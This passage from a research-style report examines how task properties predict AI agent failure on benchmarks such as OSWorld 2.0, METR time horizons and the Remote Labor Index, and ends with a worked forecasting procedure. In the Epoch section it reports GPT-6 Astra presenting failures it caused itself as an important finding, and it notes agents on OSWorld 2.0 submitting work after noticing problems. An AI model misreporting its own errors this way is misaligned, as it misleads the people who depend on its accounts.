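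The robot tasks also gave agents no chance to recover, because the model wrote its whole plan before the simulator carried it out and a person judged the result. An agent that could look at the table after each move might have noticed the full gripper. For the web and operating-system tests, the researchers started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so its score was likely to fall somewhat even without the added length.

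### What the automated judge found

Wang and colleagues had a language model assign each failed run to one of seven categories. Planning errors accounted for 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's. Wang and colleagues concluded that planning errors and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but they break the categories down by domain and by model, not by length, so their published figures don't show whether either type becomes more common in longer tasks.

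Planning error is also a very broad category, covering missing steps, steps in the wrong order and badly written commands. It accounted for 95% of failures in the robot tasks, which is unsurprising because the agent only had to write a plan.

The researchers checked the judge on 40 failed runs, about 2% of the total. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The judge scored 0.84 against one human expert, but two human experts scored only 0.61 against each other. The judge may therefore have matched one person's way of applying labels that other people would apply differently. Its labels are reliable enough to support findings of large differences, but not small ones.

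The two models often stalled for different reasons on the operating-system tasks. Memory limits, where earlier information no longer fits in what the model can read, caused 25% of GPT-5-mini's failures. Claude rarely failed that way. It missed a change or an error message in its environment in 44% of its failures and misunderstood the instructions in 23%. One caption in the paper names two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for these runs, so there is some doubt about which models were tested.

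### Nearly finished work

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tests agents on much longer office and professional work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim using receipts in an email account, charges in a bank account and details from an old report. A new email may change the requirements while the agent works.

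The benchmark scores each task on about 27 checkpoints. When it came out in June 2026, the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the available credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. The researchers read the agents' runs and found five recurring causes of failure:

1. Agents missed information. In a purchasing task, a chat message overrode an earlier rule, and the agent carried on with the old one. Agents also guessed when they should have asked the user.
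2. Agents reacted too slowly. A pop-up kept moving around the screen, so by the time the agent clicked on the close button it had seen, the button was somewhere else.
3. Agents lacked specialised knowledge. One rebuilt a metal bracket from an engineering drawing, and the result looked plausible but had the wrong geometry.
4. Agents didn't check their work, or noticed a problem and submitted anyway.
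5. Agents forgot details that they had gathered hundreds of steps earlier.

Agents did worst when they had to infer unstated facts, keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting records or notice changes. All of these involve hidden information, which makes it one of the closest matches between a game property and failure at real work. The researchers also checked in each run whether the agent had reached the difficulty and failed because of it.

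Agents also did worse on tasks that take people longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. But short tasks were often hard too. Of those that take a person under half an hour, 44% were hard for agents and only 11% were easy.

Scores have risen since June. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% of tasks completed and 77.9% of the available credit. That completion rate was the highest on AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) as of 1 September, and twice the rate at launch. Part of the gain may have come about because Anthropic used a later release and modified some tasks and the grading. OpenAI reports 72.6% of the available credit for GPT-6 Astra, on a subset of the tasks.

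### Do mistakes compound, or do agents recover?

The OSWorld 2.0 scores point to differences between tasks more than to a risk of fatal error that builds up steadily from step to step. The best agent passed every checkpoint on one task in five. If it had an independent 55% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would pass them all about once in ten million attempts. It must have got nearly everything right on some tasks and much less on others.

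A long history can itself make agents fail, though. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews a 2025 study of web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of tasks when the history was short. Success fell below 10% when the researchers placed the same tasks in a longer history, even though the model could still read everything it needed. The agents mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. In another study in the review, coding agents in long conversations reread files and repeated commands that had already failed.

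Agents also spend little effort correcting their mistakes. On OSWorld 2.0, recovery and repair made up less than 7% of every model's activity. METR found that newer models adapt to mistakes much better than GPT-4 did, but its comparison included no models after o1.

A wrong turn matters much less when the agent can go back. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search the web for answers to obscure questions. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for ambassadors, then for Nobel laureates, and found the man only when it combined the two. On BrowseComp, a set of such questions, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. These agents just read pages, so a bad search only wasted time.

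Agents changed direction much less often on Terminal-Bench. Their commands there create and alter files, so an early mistake can limit what a coding agent does later, just as a misplaced box can limit later moves in Sokoban.

### Early doubts say little about the result

Search agents recover so often that it is hard to tell early which runs will fail. Li and colleagues had five open models, the largest with a trillion parameters, attempt 646 questions eight times each. At every step, the model had to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also calculated several measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

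Stated confidence at the last step separated failed runs from successful ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through a run, no single measure did better than 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, all of them were below 0.70. Combining the measures didn't help. Confidence reported before the agent's last change of direction was almost unrelated to the result, because it applied to a search the agent then abandoned.

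Failure could be predicted earlier in coding tasks. On Terminal-Bench, confidence halfway through a run predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 across the three models tested. This fits the idea that early steps matter more when they leave lasting changes, but the evidence comes from only 89 tasks.

Li and colleagues then compared two ways of using the agent's confidence. One method makes the agent stop and rethink whenever its confidence drops. The other lets the agent finish, then restarts it if its final confidence is low. For a similar number of steps, restarting produced more correct answers with both models and on all three question sets.

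### Hard tasks and runs going wrong

Li and colleagues' AUROC of 0.85 may still overstate how well confidence detects a failing run, because they compared runs on different questions and a model could simply be less confident on harder ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues controlled for task difficulty by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model.

The next table shows the results of about 80,000 attempts by three Llama 3 models at software tasks. A turn is one round of the agent's loop.

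| Information used | AUROC, all runs | AUROC, same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model fails the task, with no view of the run | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |

In the usual test, the best predictor used no information from the run itself. Predictors that did use the run gained little from the first few turns and somewhat more from later ones. The later rows cover fewer runs, because some had already ended, but the signal also grew among runs that lasted at least ten turns. In a second collection, of 67,000 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder, the same-task figure stayed at about 0.50 even after 20 turns.

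Other methods did no better early on. EarlyEval, a published system for predicting failure, scored between 0.49 and 0.52 after one step. Looking for warning signs in the internal activity of two open models gave average scores of about 0.51. For one of these models, there was enough data to rule out a strong early signal, but not a weak one.

Failures were also harder to foresee in stronger models. Across runs by 17 models, the same-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Weaker models may fail in more obvious ways, such as getting stuck in loops, though the study didn't test that explanation.

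Stopping runs early helps only if the monitor is very accurate, because every false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget and found that early stopping helped only once the same-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. Knowing which tasks were hard was far more useful. Under one budget, an agent solved 53 of 500 tasks when it took them in turn, and about 167 when it started with tasks that used little of the budget and that another model had found easy. The replay used the actual amount of budget each task consumed, which nobody would know exactly in advance.

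Monitors may do better if they wait and use more direct evidence of progress. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that raises no alarm in the first 20 steps and learns from the results of intermediate tests. Its developers report that agents processed 15% to 20% less text with it.

### Task, chance or scaffold?

Repeated attempts show roughly how much an agent's success depends on the task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had records of two models that each attempted the same 500 software tasks ten times. One model got the same result all ten times on 59% of the tasks, and the other on 65%. The models also tended to succeed on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.86 between their success rates. The task therefore determined most results for a given model. On the remaining 35% to 41% of tasks, the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so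 chance decided at least part of the outcome.

Stalls are most clearly linked to hidden or changing information in the task. Some errors can happen only if the environment changes on its own, such as missing a message that arrives while the agent is working or clicking the wrong spot because a pop-up moved. Early trouble also seems to matter more when changes to files persist.

Forgetting depends more on the model and the scaffold. GPT-5-mini ran into memory limits far more often than Claude on the same operating-system tasks, and software that managed a model's memory raised scores sharply on ARC-AGI-3. A scaffold can also help simply by allowing several actions at a time. Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that way, compared with 13.9% when it could take only one action at a time.

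Repeating failed actions was largely a weakness of older models, at least on METR's tasks. Giving up and submitting without checking are harder to explain. Errors are easier to miss when a task has no built-in test, but agents on OSWorld 2.0 also submitted work after noticing that something was wrong. To tell whether such stalls come from the task or from chance, researchers would need to check whether an agent stalls the same way every time it attempts the same task. Wang and colleagues ran their tasks three times and labelled the failures, but they don't report how often the labels matched across runs.

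## How should a forecaster use task properties, and how long do they hold?

A forecaster might want to know which tasks today's agents will fail, or which tasks agents will still fail in two years. Task properties help answer the first question, and researchers can test how well they predict failure on tasks that weren't used to build the predictor, as Ge and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues did. The second question is harder because it also depends on how fast agents improve and whether a property slows that improvement. Few people have written down such forecasts early enough for them to be checked. Two people who did, one forecasting Atari and the other software, were too cautious.

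### The 2016 Atari forecast

In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to beat professional game testers at all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. The question included Frostbite as an example of a game that requires planning towards sub-goals and had been difficult for DQN. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

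The median answers were a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers, but each saw a subset of the questions, and only about 20 answered each version of this one.

Agent57 beat the human score on all 57 standard Atari games in 2020. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, judged that the task was now more likely than not feasible. Although there are hundreds of Atari games, she expected similar success on the rest because researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a longer list.

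The result came a year before the date by which researchers had given it a 10% chance of happening. That is only weak evidence of poor judgement, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Frostbite, the example in the question, is more informative. It had been one of DQN's worst games, but it wasn't among the six on which MuZero failed in 2019, and the last game to be solved was Skiing.

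### Messy tasks improved as fast as clean ones

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, on both messier and cleaner tasks. These similar gains weaken the case for using METR's messiness score to forecast slow progress on realistic work.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how long a messiness factor holds agents back. A rise of 40 points in 28 months is about 1.4 points a month. Each factor lowered success by about 8 points, which is about six months of progress at that rate, and three extra factors amount to about a year and a half. The estimate is crude because the 8-point figure also includes longer tasks, and it doesn't cover work much messier than METR's tasks.

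A delay of this kind matters much less in the long run than a slower rate of improvement. In an example from METR's paper, o1 has a time horizon of 39 minutes, and at the assumed growth rate, agents would reach month-long tasks 4.8 years after its release. If o1's horizon had been half as long, they would get there only 0.6 years later. If the horizon took twice as long to double, they would get there 4.8 years later. So a forecaster who expects a property to cause a plateau needs evidence that the property slows progress, and a low success rate today doesn't provide that.

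### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as making an animated advertisement or turning an old floor plan into a 3D model. People compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good. When the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs released the index in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%.

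Scores on these projects rose quickly in 2026, although a forecaster could have given good reasons to expect slow progress. The projects have no built-in test of success, humans grade them, and much of the work requires visual software. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, with Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

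Better models probably explain only part of the increase. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent, which criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. The center found that this critic improved results but doesn't report by how much.

The index also gives forecasters a reason not to rely on task length. Agents' success rates did not fall on projects that had taken professionals longer, and if anything rose slightly. The agents could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art that takes a person hours. Agents still fail most projects of every length, which would make a relationship with length hard to detect, so one may yet appear.

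Even a high score wouldn't mean agents could replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike many jobs.

### Why these forecasts expire

One reason is that a known weakness attracts research. DQN's score of zero on Montezuma's Revenge led to years of work on novelty bonuses. Benchmarks strengthen this effect. In a note on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) explains that it and most other benchmark developers mostly build tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. AI developers can also train models on any task that a program can grade. Scores on a new benchmark are therefore likely to rise quickly, whatever properties its tasks share.

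Another reason is that researchers choose properties by looking at what current models get wrong, as METR did with its messiness factors, and later models may make different mistakes.

The Center for AI Safety ran into a similar problem with an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. It tuned the judge on four older models so that the judge accepted about as many projects as people did, roughly 3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

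| Model | Projects people accepted | Projects the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, even though its estimates of the success rate no longer held. Similarly, Atari's sparse-reward label still identified most of MuZero's failures, but Agent57 had no failures to predict.

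Finally, a new method can remove the reason a property made a task hard. A higher discount factor let agents learn from the late penalties in Skiing. Leading models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in about five months, and software that preserved the agent's memory removed much of the difficulty of hidden rules.

### Looking two years ahead

Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* describes a forecast that lasted about a month. On 14 January 2026, the forecaster predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, and probably between 15 and 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. The forecaster, who by then worked at METR, decided that 24 hours was far too low and raised the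 guess to more than 100.

The February estimate was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's later corrections mostly lowered it. The new guess may also be impossible to check, because the best models already solve most of METR's tasks, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledges.

Small differences in the assumed growth rate lead to very different forecasts over two years. If an agent's horizon is eight hours today and doubles every seven months, it will be about 86 hours in two years. If it doubles every four months, it will be 512 hours. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four models to METR's results. All four fit the past data equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

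Length may also stop being a useful measure for very long tasks. The *Planned Obsolescence* post argues that people can rarely split a one-hour debugging task among several workers, but can nearly always split a project that would take one person years. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of them might make steady progress on much larger projects. The post says this probably wouldn't fully work, because splitting up a project is difficult. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers can complete without the wider context might be a two-month task.

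### Gaps that have lasted

Some gaps have survived several generations of models. NetHack became a test for learning agents in 2020, and as of April 2026 Matthews and colleagues knew of no AI that had won it. Gaps between types of work can also take years to close. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If both horizons doubled every seven months, computer use would stay three to four years behind. That gap may have narrowed, since the best models now complete nearly all of Artificial Analysis' short office tasks from screenshots.

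The best current evidence of a remaining gap comes from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which tested models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

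The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The newest models still do worse on work that requires judgement. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard.

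These results show that the gap exists now, but not that it will last. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. A fair test of whether the gap lasts would keep the same tasks and grade successive models on them for several years.

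The remaining weaknesses are also harder to turn into predictions. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors, which makes the gaps harder to describe. People can easily agree on whether a task has a built-in test, but they may disagree on how much judgement it needs, and a forecaster can't test a property that people rate inconsistently.

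### A worked forecast

This example is an illustration, not a forecast for any particular agent. Suppose an agent has a time horizon of eight hours and faces a software task that would take a person two hours. METR's formula, with a slope of 0.87, gives:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (2 / 8)^0.87) = 77%

With this slope of 0.6 per doubling, halving a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. The odds are even at eight hours, 1.8 to 1 at four hours and 3.3 to 1 (a 77% chance) at two hours.

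The slope matches METR's 2025 finding that agents' 80% horizons were about a fifth of their 50% horizons. Newer models' results suggest different slopes, but METR (2026) found in March that a single slope for all models predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than a separate slope for each model. Its figures imply a shared slope of about 0.84, very close to the one used here.

Suppose the task has three more messiness factors than the average METR task. Each factor lowers the estimate by about 8 points, so together they lower it by 24 points, to 53%. The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions.

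| Assumption | From length alone | With three extra messiness factors |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 77% | 53% |
| The agent's horizon is really 4 hours | 65% | 40% |
| The agent's horizon is really 16 hours | 86% | 62% |
| The task really takes a person 30 minutes | 92% | 67% |
| The task really takes a person 8 hours | 50% | 26% |
| The messiness penalty has halved since 2025 | 77% | 65% |
| The task is visual computer use, with a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter | 6–12% | Below zero |

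All of these assumptions are plausible. METR's error bars have usually covered about a factor of two in each direction, and a researcher's guess at a task's length can easily be wrong by a factor of four. The messiness penalty is based on models released by mid-2025, but an agent with an eight-hour horizon would be from 2026.

The impossible result in the last row comes from subtracting a fixed number of points for each factor. A forecaster can avoid it by dividing the odds of success by 1.4 for each factor instead. One factor still lowers a 50% chance by about 8 points, and the main example changes only from 53% to 55%. But for a task that starts with a 20% chance, the result is 8% instead of −4%.

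A different scaffold could also change the answer, and the formula has no term for it. METR measured time horizons with its own scaffolds, while a company's scaffold might have better memory or fewer tools.

An agent often gets the same result every time it tries a task, so the 53% mostly reflects uncertainty about whether the agent can do this task, rather than an independent chance of success on each attempt. The forecaster would learn more from a few trial runs, where they are safe and affordable, than from any adjustment for messiness.

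### A short procedure

A forecaster who can't run such a trial could follow these steps:

1. **Start from length.** Estimate how long the task would take a competent person who is new to the project, and apply METR's formula. This makes sense only for work similar to METR's tasks. Even in software, METR notes, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance jobs, which should roughly track the hours they take, and a model's success rate. The formula also can't support claims of near-perfect reliability. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.
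2. **Adjust only for properties that have passed a test on unseen tasks.** The ratings by Ge and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues have done so. METR calculated its messiness penalty from the same tasks that the penalty describes, so a forecaster should give it less weight.
3. **Widen the range for a new domain.** If nobody has shown that length predicts success there, start instead from the average success rate of similar agents on similar work. On the Remote Labor Index, that rate would have been a better starting point than the hours a project took.
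4. **Set an expiry date.** In the worked example, one doubling of the agent's horizon raises the estimate from length alone from 77% to 86%, and recent doublings have taken roughly four to seven months. A reasonable rule is to redo the forecast after six months, or sooner if a major new model or scaffold comes out. For dates further ahead, it is safer to forecast which tasks agents will master first than to forecast their success rates.
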